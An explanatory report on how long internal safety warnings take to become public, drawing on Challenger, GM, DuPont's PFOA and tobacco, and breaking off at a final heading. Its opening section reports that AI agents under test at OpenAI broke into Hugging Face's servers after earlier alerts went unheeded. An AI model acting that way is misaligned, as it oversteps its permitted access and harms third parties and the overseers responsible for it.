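# How Long Internal Safety Warnings Take to Become Public, and Why

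## What counts as an internal warning, and when it becomes public

An internal safety warning is a statement by someone inside an organisation that its product or activity may cause serious harm. Engineers, company doctors and researchers have written such warnings, and the public has often learned of them late, after an accident, a lawsuit or a leak. Historians, accident investigators and courts have reconstructed many of these delays from the organisations' own papers.

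The delay ranges from days to decades. Cigarette makers and the chemical company DuPont held evidence of harm for decades before their customers and neighbours saw it. The delay was far shorter in July 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) under test at the AI company OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 19 July, and a day later the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made its models' involvement public on 21 July, according to an earlier Fortune article (2026). But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff saw no need to stop the test after another alert on 27 June, and that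 an internal team had noticed some of the same behaviour a month before that. The delay is therefore two days, 24 days or about eight weeks, depending on whether it is counted from the July alert, the June alert or the team's observation.

### What a warning is, and what it is not

In this report, an internal warning is a dated, documented statement by someone inside an organisation that its product or activity may cause serious harm. The warning must have a date, an author and a text because the delay can't be measured without them.

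A memo written before the Challenger accident is a good example of an internal warning because it has a date, a named author and a senior addressee, and it describes a danger. The space shuttle broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. Six months earlier, on 31 July 1985, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had sent the company's vice president of engineering a memo with the subject line *SRM O-Ring Erosion/Potential Failure Criticality* (1985). He wrote it "to insure that management is fully aware of the seriousness" of the problem.

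Rumour does not count as an internal warning, even if it is accurate, because it leaves no date from which to measure the delay. A recollection years later that "everyone knew" has the same problem.

A routine risk entry usually doesn't count as a warning either. NASA kept a Critical Items List of shuttle parts whose failure could lead to the loss of the vehicle or crew, and in November 1980 it added the booster joint. The classification alone shows only that the joint mattered, but the text beneath it comes much closer to a warning. There, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found, NASA stated that it did not know whether the backup O-ring would seal if the main one failed after the motor had built up pressure.

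A finding is also not a warning until someone has interpreted it. In a 1977 test, Thiokol used water to pressurize a booster case to about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The two walls of the joint bent apart, although the design analysis had predicted that they would close. Thiokol passed the measurements to NASA, but Thiokol's engineers did not believe that they proved a significant problem. At that point, nobody had written down how the joint's movement might endanger a crew.

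### Where the count starts

Disputes about a delay are very often about when it began. Counting from the first anomaly gives the earliest date, which for Challenger would be the 1977 test, and leads to the harshest judgement of the organisation. But large engineering programmes produce anomalies all the time, and most never lead to a serious problem, so counting this way means blaming an organisation for missing a danger that no one had yet recognised.

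The first written warnings followed within months. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster programme, read the test data differently from Thiokol. On 21 October 1977 Leon Ray reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable", because the seal could leak. On 9 January 1978 John Miller, a branch chief at Marshall, signed a memo, drafted by Ray, stating that proper sealing of the joint was "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure".

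If the delay is counted from the first warning to reach a decision-maker, its start date depends on how much authority a "decision-maker" must have. The Presidential Commission concluded that the people who decided to launch Challenger did not know the recent history of O-ring trouble, so under a strict definition the delay has no start date. It began in January 1979 if the definition is loose enough to include Marshall's booster project manager, who received a second Miller memo that month.

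The last possible starting point is the date on which the organisation "knew" in law, which tends to be late. General Motors fitted several of its cars with an ignition switch that slipped too easily out of the "Run" position, which could cut the engine and disable the front airbags. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*, prosecutors accused the company of concealing the defect from the spring of 2012 until February 2014, about 20 months. By that spring, the investigating engineers, supervisors and company lawyers knew that the switch was connected to airbag failures in fatal crashes. According to the same document, engineers knew before production began in 2002 that the switch moved too easily, because a prototype had failed GM's specification. In 2004 and 2005, as drivers reported sudden stalls, engineers considered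 a repair but decided that the switch posed no safety concern. The delay is about twelve years if counted from 2002 and about nine if counted from 2005. Prosecutors charged the shortest period, presumably because it was the easiest to prove.

### What a company knows in law

A company has no mind of its own, so a court must decide whose knowledge to treat as the company's. Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, illustrates the difficulty with the example of someone who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96. This person has all the information needed to say whether the total reaches five dollars, but does not know the answer before adding the amounts. In a large company, different people often hold the pieces of information, and nobody has put them together.

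According to Diamantis, most American federal courts attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer but require prosecutors to find one employee who knew everything the offence requires. A company can therefore gain by keeping knowledge scattered among its employees. A rival rule adds together what different employees knew. Its best-known statement is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). On 31 occasions a customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the reports the law requires for such sums. The trial judge told the jury that if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew them all. The bank objected that this would convict it merely for poor internal communication. The appeal judges upheld the instruction, reasoning that large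 companies routinely divide up knowledge and cannot plead innocence on the grounds that no single person had all of it.

Lawyers disagree about how widely courts have accepted this "collective knowledge" rule. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, an article in the University of Chicago's law review, describes it as widely adopted but sparingly used. The law firm Covington, in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), says that acceptance is far from universal, and that courts have generally refused to combine several employees' states of mind in the same way to establish a company's guilty intent.

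Investors who sue after a disaster must show that someone in authority knew, or recklessly ignored, that the company's statements were misleading. Langevoort (2019), in *Disasters and Disclosures*, finds courts reluctant to count knowledge that lies "scattered piecemeal among many different persons". Courts do recognize that if they considered only what executives knew, executives would signal to subordinates to keep bad news from them. American securities law also contains no clear-cut duty to disclose a serious risk, so in many circumstances a company can lawfully tell its investors nothing about a danger it knows of.

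For a long time, English law was even narrower. For most offences that require a guilty state of mind, prosecutors had to prove it in someone who represented the company's "directing mind and will", normally a director. The Law Commission's *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022) records the complaint that this made small firms easier to convict than large ones, whose directors are further from the conduct. Parliament has since extended the test to senior managers. The extension covers economic crimes from December 2023 (HSF Kramer, *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences*) and every offence from 29 June 2026 (Osborne Clarke, *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability*, 2026).

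By contrast, under the American consumer-product rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Imputed knowledge* (2013), a firm has reportable information as soon as an employee who could be expected to appreciate its significance receives it. The firm is also deemed to know whatever it would have discovered by taking reasonable care. The same memo to an engineer may therefore make a company aware at once under one body of law and not at all under another, so the legal date of awareness is a poor starting point for comparing cases.

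### Four intervals

Between the first anomaly and the public lie four intervals, and a warning can stall in any of them.

Before an anomaly becomes a written warning, someone has to notice it, understand what it could mean and write that down. At Marshall this took months. At GM, engineers knew about the stalls by 2005, but according to the department's account, staff connected them to the airbags only by 2012.

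To reach a decision-maker, a written warning must be escalated, meaning passed up to someone with authority to act on it. Escalation can fail very quietly. Miller got no response to the 1978 memo. The second shuttle flight came back in November 1981 with a burned O-ring, the first such damage in flight, but nobody reported it at the top-level readiness review for the next launch.

Once a warning reaches a decision-maker, the law often sets a deadline for reporting it to a regulator. GM was required to report a safety defect within five days but took about 20 months. This interval does not exist for an organisation with no safety regulator.

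Reporting a warning to a regulator does not make it public, so there is a further wait before the regulator or company releases it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Time computations* (2005) and the section that follows it, the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission does not routinely release a firm's report until its staff have made a preliminary finding of hazard. The Commission also ordinarily gives manufacturers 30 days' notice before publicising information that identifies them. The same rules are much stricter about the earlier steps. They allow five days for information to reach the chief executive or the responsible official, ten days for an investigation and 24 hours to report, which adds up to sixteen days, not counting weekends and holidays.

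### Two delays and one rule

Delay can be measured from the first internal warning to either of two dates. Hazard delay ends when the public learns of the danger, and knowledge delay ends when the public learns that the organisation had been warned.

Suppose an engineer at a company that makes battery chargers writes a memo on 1 March 2010 saying that the charger can overheat and set a house on fire. On 1 March 2013, a testing laboratory publishes the same conclusion after examining burnt-out chargers, and the company expresses surprise and recalls the product. On 1 March 2019, a judge unseals the engineer's memo in a lawsuit. The hazard delay is three years, during which customers kept using a charger they might have unplugged. The knowledge delay is nine years, which is how long the company avoided the question of what it had known. If the engineer had given the memo to a newspaper on 1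 March 2011, both delays would have ended that day, at one year. The knowledge delay can hardly be shorter than the hazard delay, since anyone who learns that a company had a warning also learns what the warning was about.

The danger Boisjoly described in his memo became public before the memo did, as with the charger but on a smaller scale. The accident revealed the danger on 28 January 1986. But a manager had stamped the memo "COMPANY PRIVATE", and Boisjoly later recounted that few people saw it until he read it to the Presidential Commission on 25 February.

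A public statement ends the hazard delay only if it conveys the danger. In June 2005 GM publicly acknowledged the faulty switch but assured drivers that it posed no safety concern, so the delay continued.

In every case, the count starts with the first dated document that states the danger, and this report identifies what made the warning public. For Challenger, that document is Miller's memo of 9 January 1978, because Ray's report of the previous October predicted a leak without describing the consequences. This rule tends to give late starting dates because it ignores spoken warnings that nobody wrote down. It does not remove hindsight bias, which makes a memo seem more telling once the outcome is known, or truncation, the bias that arises because only warnings that are already public can be counted.

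Internal warnings often become public through forced disclosure, when an accident, leak, lawsuit, subpoena or outside discovery reveals them without the organisation choosing to. The delay in these cases is only a minimum for how long the organisation would have stayed silent if left alone, so it is important to name what ended the silence.

Five competing explanations could account for these silences. One is calculation, where managers understand the danger but keep quiet because they expect to lose more by disclosing it. Another is failure to recognise the danger, because people have lived with an anomaly for so long without disaster that they no longer see it as a threat. Or the evidence may be uncertain, so that competent and honest people can read it either way until more harm has accumulated. Confidentiality agreements or fear for their jobs may silence employees who do understand the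 danger. And regulators, who have the power to act, may be told too little to see that they should. The explanations differ on where the warning stops. Calculation requires that the warning reached somebody with the authority to disclose it, while failure to recognise the danger does not, so which explanation fits a case depends largely on how far up the warning went.

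## Silence as a calculation: tobacco and DuPont

The simplest explanation for a long silence is that it is profitable. A company that discloses a danger bears the cost at once, in lost sales or new equipment, while a company that keeps quiet may pay decades later or never. Shapira and Zingales (2023) make a detailed case for this view in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, using internal documents that DuPont had to hand over in lawsuits about PFOA, a chemical it used to make the non-stick coating Teflon.

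### DuPont's choice in 1984

DuPont began buying PFOA, also known as C8, in 1951 and used it at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it into the Ohio River, the air and local landfills. PFOA does not break down in the environment, and it accumulates in human blood.

DuPont's staff noticed signs of harm early. By the early 1960s, its chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1970, its scientists described the chemical as "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested". A company physician noted unusually high levels of liver enzymes in workers' blood in 1978, and a year later the company's laboratory reported that PFOA ulcerated the corneas of rats and killed dogs.

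In 1981, DuPont's chief medical officer told the vice president in charge of Teflon that 3M, the company's supplier, had reported eye defects in the foetuses of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with PFOA while pregnant, and two had defects of the eyes and nostrils. Seven births are too few to prove anything, but under DuPont's own guidelines a rate of 20% was alarming. The company moved its women workers out of the unit but did not tell the regulator or the neighbours.

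In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from nearby communities, and several samples contained PFOA. That May the heads of the business units met at headquarters. According to a memo of the meeting, they could stop using PFOA, keep using it but invest in cutting emissions, or carry on as before. An incinerator for the waste would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. They carried on as before, and DuPont doubled production. The first version of *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2017) adds that the executives acknowledged that the legal and medical departments would recommend giving up the chemical altogether.

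The neighbours found out through a lawsuit over dead cattle. The Tennants, a farming family, sued DuPont in the late 1990s after their herd drank from a creek near a DuPont landfill and died. Their lawyer, Robert Bilott, spotted an obscure reference to PFOA among thousands of documents. People who drank the local water then brought a class action, which DuPont settled in 2005 for a reported $107 million. It also agreed to pay for health research and medical monitoring worth about $350 million. That same year, it paid the federal regulator $16.5 million for failing to disclose what it knew. In 2012 an independent science panel linked PFOA to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer, and in 2017 DuPont settled about 3,500 personal claims for $670 million.

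The hazard delay was roughly three decades, counted from the 1970 description, because residents did not know until the 2000s that PFOA was in their water. The knowledge delay was about as long, because the lawsuits that alerted residents also made DuPont's papers public.

### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose that managers can prevent a harm today at a cost C. If they do nothing, the company may later have to pay for the damage. Silence is the cheaper course when

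C > p × L / (1 + r)^T

where p is the chance that the company will be held liable, L is the liability, r is the yearly discount rate and T is the number of years until the bill arrives.

At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $1 billion bill due in 30 years is equivalent to about $57 million today. If managers see a one-in-four chance of having to pay it, the figure falls to about $14 million, and any precaution that costs more than that is a loss to the company. If the bill were due in ten years, with the same chance of having to pay, it would be worth spending up to about $96 million to avoid it.

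For DuPont, Shapira and Zingales estimate that building and running the incinerator until 2013, when the company stopped using PFOA, would have cost about $19 million in 1984 money. The known fines and settlements came to more than $1.1 billion, but nearly all of that fell due 21 or 33 years after the decision. Discounted at 9.8%, the interest rate on short-term government debt in 1984, the total was worth only about $100 million, of which the $670 million settlement of 2017 accounts for about $31 million. Polluting was therefore the better choice for shareholders as long as the chance of having to pay was below 19% ($19 million divided by $100 million).

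The decision was bad for everyone else. The same paper estimates the harm to the health of 70,000 local people at $310 million or more in 1984 dollars, counting only the diseases on the science panel's list. But giving up PFOA entirely was never close to being in the company's interest. The chemical brought in profits worth about $1.1 billion in 1984 dollars, so even if managers had been certain the company would pay every later fine and settlement, stopping would have cost it eleven times as much.

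The 19% break-even probability depends heavily on the high interest rates of 1984. At 5% a year, the same payments would have been worth about $300 million, and the probability would have been below 10%.

Shapira and Zingales argue that DuPont paid only because several unlikely things happened. A family connection led the Tennants to Bilott, who knew what to look for because his firm normally defended companies like DuPont. In 1999 West Virginia's courts began to let people who were not yet ill claim the cost of medical monitoring. The class-action lawyers used settlement money to pay residents $400 each to give blood, which created the data the science panel needed. The plaintiffs also obtained private emails in which one of DuPont's own lawyers described the company's suppression of information. If each of these four events had an even chance, all four would happen only about 6% of the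 time.

That reasoning is weaker than it seems, because any particular route to exposure looks improbable in retrospect, and what matters is the chance of exposure by any route. The paper has two better pieces of evidence. In Minnesota, where the courts had not adopted monitoring claims, litigation against 3M over the same chemical made no progress until DuPont's papers emerged. And in 1991, when the federal regulator offered chemical companies reduced penalties for reporting risks late, it received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. Many companies had evidently been withholding information about risks without getting caught.

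Managers can also reduce the chance of liability (p) or lengthen the delay before the company pays (T). In 1994 DuPont sent senior officials numbered copies of a paper on PFOA, which they had to return for shredding, and one of its lawyers ran workshops on what not to write down. The larger the potential fine, the more worthwhile such measures become, so making companies pay sooner is a more promising deterrent than making them pay more. Had DuPont's payments come ten years earlier, they would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and the break-even probability would have been 7.4%. For payments twenty years earlier, Shapira and Zingales give $746 million, although their discount rate yields about $650 million. On either figure, polluting would have been profitable only if the chance of liability was below 3%.

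### Whether anyone did the sum

The break-even figure is a reconstruction made more than thirty years after the event. Shapira and Zingales cite no DuPont document that estimates the chance of getting caught. In the first version of their paper, they describe the minutes of the 1984 meeting as a careful cost-benefit analysis and say that DuPont considered possible large legal liabilities at every key juncture. The executives therefore considered future liability as well as the price of the incinerator, but the 2023 version reports no estimate they made of the size of that liability. Shapira and Zingales also warn that the documents do not necessarily show anyone consciously deciding to harm others. They find mostly "sins of omission", such as leaving warning signs uninvestigated, at a time when the extent of the harm was truly uncertain.

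The paper's evidence that the executives expected a very large bill includes insiders' description of PFOA as the company's "number one legal issue". But the paper dates this phrase to the 1980s in one passage and to the early 1990s in another. If the later date is right, the phrase is weak evidence of what the executives expected in 1984.

According to the minutes of a 1991 meeting, DuPont's scientists had asked to study how PFOA affected workers, and the business side replied, "Do the study after we are sued." That reply is much harder to explain innocently. By then, at least, some managers were treating knowledge of PFOA's effects as a legal risk.

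The people who make such calculations seldom bear the consequences. By 2003, when the national press took up the story, 19 of DuPont's 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales found no press coverage that connected the other ten with PFOA, and no sign in the papers that the board had taken part in the decision. The coverage didn't mention the business heads who did take part, either. An obituary of Richard Heckert, chief executive from 1986 to 1989, praised him for ending the production of chemicals suspected of destroying the ozone layer. Most of the 1984 directors had been eligible for awards that depended on the company's earnings.

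Silence was therefore even more profitable for the managers than for the company. This makes the 19% figure less relevant, because a manager who will leave before the company has to pay has no financial reason to disclose, even if the company is certain to be caught.

### When managers volunteer bad news

Managers sometimes reveal bad news before anyone forces them to. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) presents a mathematical model of how the risk of litigation affects that choice.

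In the model, a firm is either healthy or damaged, and only its manager knows which. The share price equals the probability investors assign to the firm being healthy, and the manager earns more when it is high. Outside news exposes a damaged firm at an average rate of μ per year, and a manager caught hiding the damage pays an expected penalty of θ. Hiding damage therefore costs the manager μθ a year on average and earns them the share price. If the damage is permanent and it is expensive to prove that a firm is healthy, the manager stays silent as long as the price is above μθ.

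During the silence the price falls gradually, because investors know that unseen damage may have occurred. When it reaches μθ, managers of damaged firms start to disclose at random, at a rate of λ/(1 − μθ) − μ per year, where λ is the rate at which healthy firms suffer damage. Disclosure must be random because if investors were sure that every damaged firm would disclose on a certain day, any firm that stayed silent that day would appear healthy. Its price would jump, so a damaged firm's manager would do better to stay silent. Some concealment therefore persists unless μθ is at least 1.

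For example, let λ be 0.2, μ be 0.1 and θ be 5, so the penalty equals five years of the reward for running a firm that everyone believes is healthy. Managers then disclose nothing until the price falls to 0.5, which takes about four years from a starting price of 1. After that, managers with damage to hide reveal it at a rate of 0.3 a year. If θ rises to 8, the initial silence shrinks to about 14 months and the disclosure rate triples to 0.9 a year.

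In variants of Marinovic and Varas's model where penalties grow with the length of the concealment, managers hide damage for a fixed period and then reveal it. The period is shorter when getting caught is much worse for them than confessing. If the damage may heal, managers wait longer in the hope of never having to report it, and some finance chiefs admitted in a survey that they do this. Rewarding whistleblowers does not eliminate concealment, because nobody would pay to investigate firms if firms never hid anything.

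The model is about investors rather than people drinking polluted water, and DuPont's case breaks two of its assumptions. In the model, the manager who hides the damage also pays the penalty and cannot influence how quickly outsiders discover the damage. If successors pay the penalty instead, θ is close to zero for the manager deciding whether to disclose, and so is the price at which disclosure begins.

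### Tobacco: a public danger and a private record

The danger of cigarettes became public long before the tobacco companies' knowledge of it did. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published a paper on smoking and lung cancer in 1939, and that an article in a leading medical journal confirmed the association in 1950. In July 1957, U.S. News & World Report published *The Truth About Smoking and Cancer*, an interview with the director of the National Cancer Institute, in an issue that also carried an advertisement for Winston cigarettes. On 11 January 1964, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*, U.S. Surgeon General Luther Terry presented more than 200 journalists with a report concluding that smoking causes lung cancer in men.

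The companies had organised their response a decade earlier. In 1953 the heads of the major American firms met to agree on a common answer to the medical reports, according to *Remembering to Forget* (Coraiola and Derry, 2020). That same year, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds wrote a survey of published cancer research. It contained little that outsiders could not look up, though histories of the industry often begin with it. In 1954 the companies told the public in *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* that recent experiments on mice were "not regarded as conclusive" and that eminent doctors had questioned their significance.

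In 1954 that was a defensible description of the science. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the judgment in the federal government's case against the industry, Kessler (2006) found that scientists reached no consensus until the 1964 report. But she condemned the gap between the companies' public and private positions, finding that in the 1950s they began a joint campaign to deny a link between smoking and disease that they acknowledged in their own documents.

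Researchers call this tactic manufactured doubt, meaning the deliberate misrepresentation of evidence to make a known harm look uncertain. In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero explains that it works because policymakers find it easiest to act when experts agree, but scientists are always uncertain about something, so a company can delay regulation by prolonging the debate. The tobacco companies paid for research through their trade association, outside consultants and law firms. Lawyers and executives helped choose the projects, most of which had no independent scientific review. Some of the studies examined whether stress, genes or a low-protein diet might explain smokers' illnesses. In a 1972 memo that SourceWatch reproduces from the court's findings, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, described a nearly twenty-year "holding strategy"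 of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

Doubt has the same financial effect as secrecy. If a jury is unsure whether cigarettes caused a smoker's cancer, p falls, and if regulators wait for more research, T grows. DuPont considered the same approach once news of PFOA began to spread. A public relations firm proposed that the company hire leading scientists, partly to keep plaintiffs from hiring them.

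### What the cigarette makers' lawyers advised

The clearest view of the industry's reasoning comes from a memo by Addison Yeaman, general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, reproduced in PBS Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*. On 17 July 1963, six months before the Surgeon General's report, he wrote that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. He was less direct about cancer, which he listed among the charges that the industry disputed but that he assumed the Surgeon General's committee would make. But he thought the odds were "greatly against" proving that smoking played no part in the disease.

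Yeaman, a lawyer paid to protect the company, saw a legal advantage in telling smokers more. With one exception, the companies had won every smoker's lawsuit that had gone to judgment, on the grounds that the smoker had accepted the risk. A warning on the packet would secure that defence for the future, so he suggested that the industry make this partial disclosure voluntarily. Its leaders instead went on denying the dangers for more than thirty years, as PBS Frontline notes, even though self-interest did not dictate silence.

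Later lawyers advised the opposite, at least about addiction. A 1980 memo in SourceWatch's *Untitled Tobacco Institute memo about addiction issue* passes on a warning from the industry's law firm that addiction was "the most potent weapon" an opposing lawyer could have in a lung cancer case. The industry could not blame a smoker's "free choice" if the smoker was addicted. According to Bero, a lawyer at Brown & Williamson advised in 1986 that its affiliate British American Tobacco "cease producing information" abroad that might help people suing the company. These memos are more direct evidence of calculated silence than the minutes of DuPont's 1984 meeting on whether to cut emissions, because the memo writers state the legal consequence and recommend silence to avoid it.

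The tobacco industry did not share its knowledge of nicotine with the Surgeon General's committee, and no Surgeon General's report declared nicotine addictive until 1988. The hazard delay for addiction was therefore about 25 years, counting from Yeaman's memo. By this measure there was no delay for lung cancer, because the danger had been published before he wrote the memo.

### From the leak to the corrective statements

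Some of the industry's papers came out in the 1980s. The Los Angeles Times (1988) quoted one from Lorillard that called the industry's research council the "best and cheapest insurance" the industry could buy. But most of the record stayed hidden until 1994. Merrell Williams, who had worked for a law firm representing Brown & Williamson, had taken copies of the company's documents. Some went to Congress, and an anonymous sender calling himself "Mr. Butts" mailed a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. That year, the heads of the tobacco companies each told a congressional hearing that they believed nicotine was not addictive, in testimony quoted in Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath*. They included the chief executive of Brown & Williamson, Yeaman's old company.

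The knowledge delay was therefore about 31 years from Yeaman's memo to the leak, or about 41 from the Reynolds survey. Glantz and other researchers published their analyses in July 1995. One of these, *Nicotine and addiction* (1995), found that staff at Brown & Williamson and British American Tobacco had studied nicotine's effects from 1962 to 1984, and that officials wrote explicitly about addiction in the early years. The leak comprised only a few thousand documents, and the companies released millions more in 1998 under a settlement with 46 states, according to Smith and McDaniel (2016), in *The Policy Dystopia Model*. Even after that, the government had to black out parts of the public copy of the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact* (2003), because a court order let the companies mark papers as confidential.

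The federal case ended in August 2006, when Kessler ruled that the companies had broken civil racketeering law. Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco* (2009) quotes her finding that they suppressed research and destroyed documents to protect themselves from lawsuits and avoid regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that she rejected one accusation, finding no proof that the companies had deliberately chosen not to sell less hazardous cigarettes.

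The financial outcome suited the companies. An appeals court had limited the available remedies during the trial. California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* reports that the government at one stage demanded $130 billion for a programme to help smokers quit, and later reduced its total demand to $14.5 billion. The judge instead ordered the companies to stop using terms such as "light" and "low tar" and to publish corrective statements about smoking. The companies appealed for years, and the first statements did not appear until 54 years after Yeaman's memo. The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* records that the statements ran in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018.

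No executive at the 1953 meeting could have expected to still be in charge when the companies were held liable. Coraiola and Derry argue that to keep the strategy going for nearly fifty years, the companies had to teach each new generation of managers what to conceal and why, and that this further deception increased their eventual liability. This may explain why such silences are so hard to end, since an executive who inherits a twenty-year-old secret must either disclose it and take the blame for two decades of concealment or leave it to a successor.

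### What lawsuits bring to light

DuPont and the tobacco companies are unusually well documented because people sued them. Bero suggests that this is partly why industry dominates the known examples of manipulated research, and points out that most industries have no archive like tobacco's. Plaintiffs can win punitive damages if they show that senior people knew of the harm, so their lawyers search for the most incriminating memos and have little reason to publicise those that show honest disagreement about rat studies. The archives also leave out companies whose managers weighed the same costs, decided to disclose and were never sued. Cases known through litigation are therefore likely to overstate how often silence is deliberate. Shapira and Zingales believe that the failure to deter such conduct is "rather pervasive", and point to news reports about Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup and Johnson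 & Johnson's talc, but they offer no statistics on how common it is.

An opposite bias leads to undercounting calculated silence. Managers who calculate well avoid leaving a record, as DuPont's workshops taught, and the most successful concealments have produced no lawsuits.

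## Failure to recognise the danger: the Challenger O-rings

DuPont's managers and the tobacco companies' lawyers kept quiet about dangers they at least partly understood. Warnings also stall when managers read and discuss them and conclude that the problem is nothing unusual. The sociologist Diane Vaughan made the best-known case for this explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of why NASA launched the shuttle in January 1986 despite eight years of written warnings about its booster joints.

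Vaughan called the process normalisation of deviance. Engineers find that a part is not behaving as designed, work out why, and decide that it is safe enough to fly again. When the shuttle returns safely, they begin to expect the fault, and they compare the next, slightly worse case with the last one instead of the original design. Vaughan writes, in a passage reproduced in Goodreads' *The Challenger Launch Decision Quotes*, that two other conditions kept this going. One was a "culture of production", in which tight schedules and budgets were part of the job. The other was structural secrecy, in which the division of labour and reporting lines filter what reaches the top, even if nobody hides anything. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) summarises structural secrecy as knowledge scattered among separate parts of the organisation.

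The British sociologist Barry Turner had proposed a related idea in the 1970s. After studying official inquiries into disasters such as the 1966 collapse of a colliery waste tip onto a school at Aberfan, he argued that disasters follow an incubation period, during which people overlook or misread a growing number of events that contradict their beliefs about a hazard. The shuttle's engineers noticed the damage to the O-rings and measured it to a thousandth of an inch, so an explanation of the accident has to account for why the measurements did not alarm their managers.

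### How erosion became acceptable

Neither NASA nor Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. In his second memo, in January 1979, John Miller of NASA's Marshall centre objected that the secondary, or backup, ring could lose contact with the metal completely. A month later his colleague Leon Ray visited two O-ring manufacturers. Staff at one said the gap the rings had to seal was larger than any they had experience with and suggested a different type of seal, but NASA did not change the design.

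The Presidential Commission traced what happened next, flight by flight:

- **November 1981.** Gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring on the second shuttle flight. Marshall did not enter the damage in its problem-tracking system.
- **December 1982.** Marshall accepted that the secondary ring was not a reliable backup and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so an official at headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch. He later said that the boosters had seemed "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".
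- **February 1984.** Two joints eroded on one flight. Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory. On this margin of about 5%, headquarters approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". Erosion, which the design had ruled out, now had a permitted depth.
- **January 1985.** On the coldest launch so far, with the joints at 53°F, gas blew past the primary rings in four joints. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made this more likely and that the next flight might behave the same way, but called the condition "not desirable but ... acceptable". By the time the analysis reached the headquarters review, it had shrunk from 18 pages to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. The chart justified flying partly by "redundancy", more than two years after NASA had stopped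 classifying the joint as redundant.
- **April 1985.** A primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and never sealed. The secondary ring held. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a launch constraint, a formal requirement to deal with a problem before flying, and then waived it for every later flight. He reasoned that the maximum applied only to rings that had sealed, and that a stronger leak test would now catch any that could not.

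The leak test contributed to the O-ring damage. Technicians forced air between the rings to check that they sealed, and the air blew holes in the putty that shielded them from hot gas. Only one of the first nine flights had damage in a field joint, the kind of joint that crews assembled at the launch site and that later failed on Challenger. After NASA raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half the flights had such damage. Mulloy and Thiokol's Brian Russell told the Commission that they had known about this effect.

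The safe returns were weak evidence that the joints were sound. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one round does not make the next one safer. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. Even if each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would be about 38%. Weeks before the launch, a federal safety panel put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000, while NASA used 1 in 100,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*. Twenty-four successes could not show which estimate was right, because their probability is about 98% on the panel's figure and nearly 100% on NASA's.

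### The memos of July 1985

By the summer of 1985, warnings were coming from several sources. On 23 July Richard Cook, a newly hired budget analyst at NASA headquarters, wrote a memo on the O-rings after talking to the agency's propulsion engineers. He later told the Presidential Commission that he had understood the problem to have "flight safety implications" as well as a potentially large cost. His superior took the memo to the comptroller and had Cook show it to the engineers. O-ring damage was also on a monthly list of threats to the budget and, according to Cook, in the annual budget presentation to NASA's head, James Beggs, that August. Beggs told investigators that he had had "no specific concerns" about the joint, but if Cook was right, the problem had been presented to him as a possible expense.

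Roger Boisjoly's memo of 31 July was much more direct. He wrote that if what had happened to the nozzle joint happened to a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and the result could be "loss of human life". Thiokol set up a task force three weeks later. But on 1 October Robert Ebeling, one of its managers, began a report with "HELP!" and complained that others in the company were delaying the work "by every possible means". In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although the task force had not solved it. Russell, who wrote the request, told the Commission he had done so "because I was asked to do it". On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, someone at Marshall marked the problem closed, which Mulloy later called an error.

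### The teleconference of 27 January

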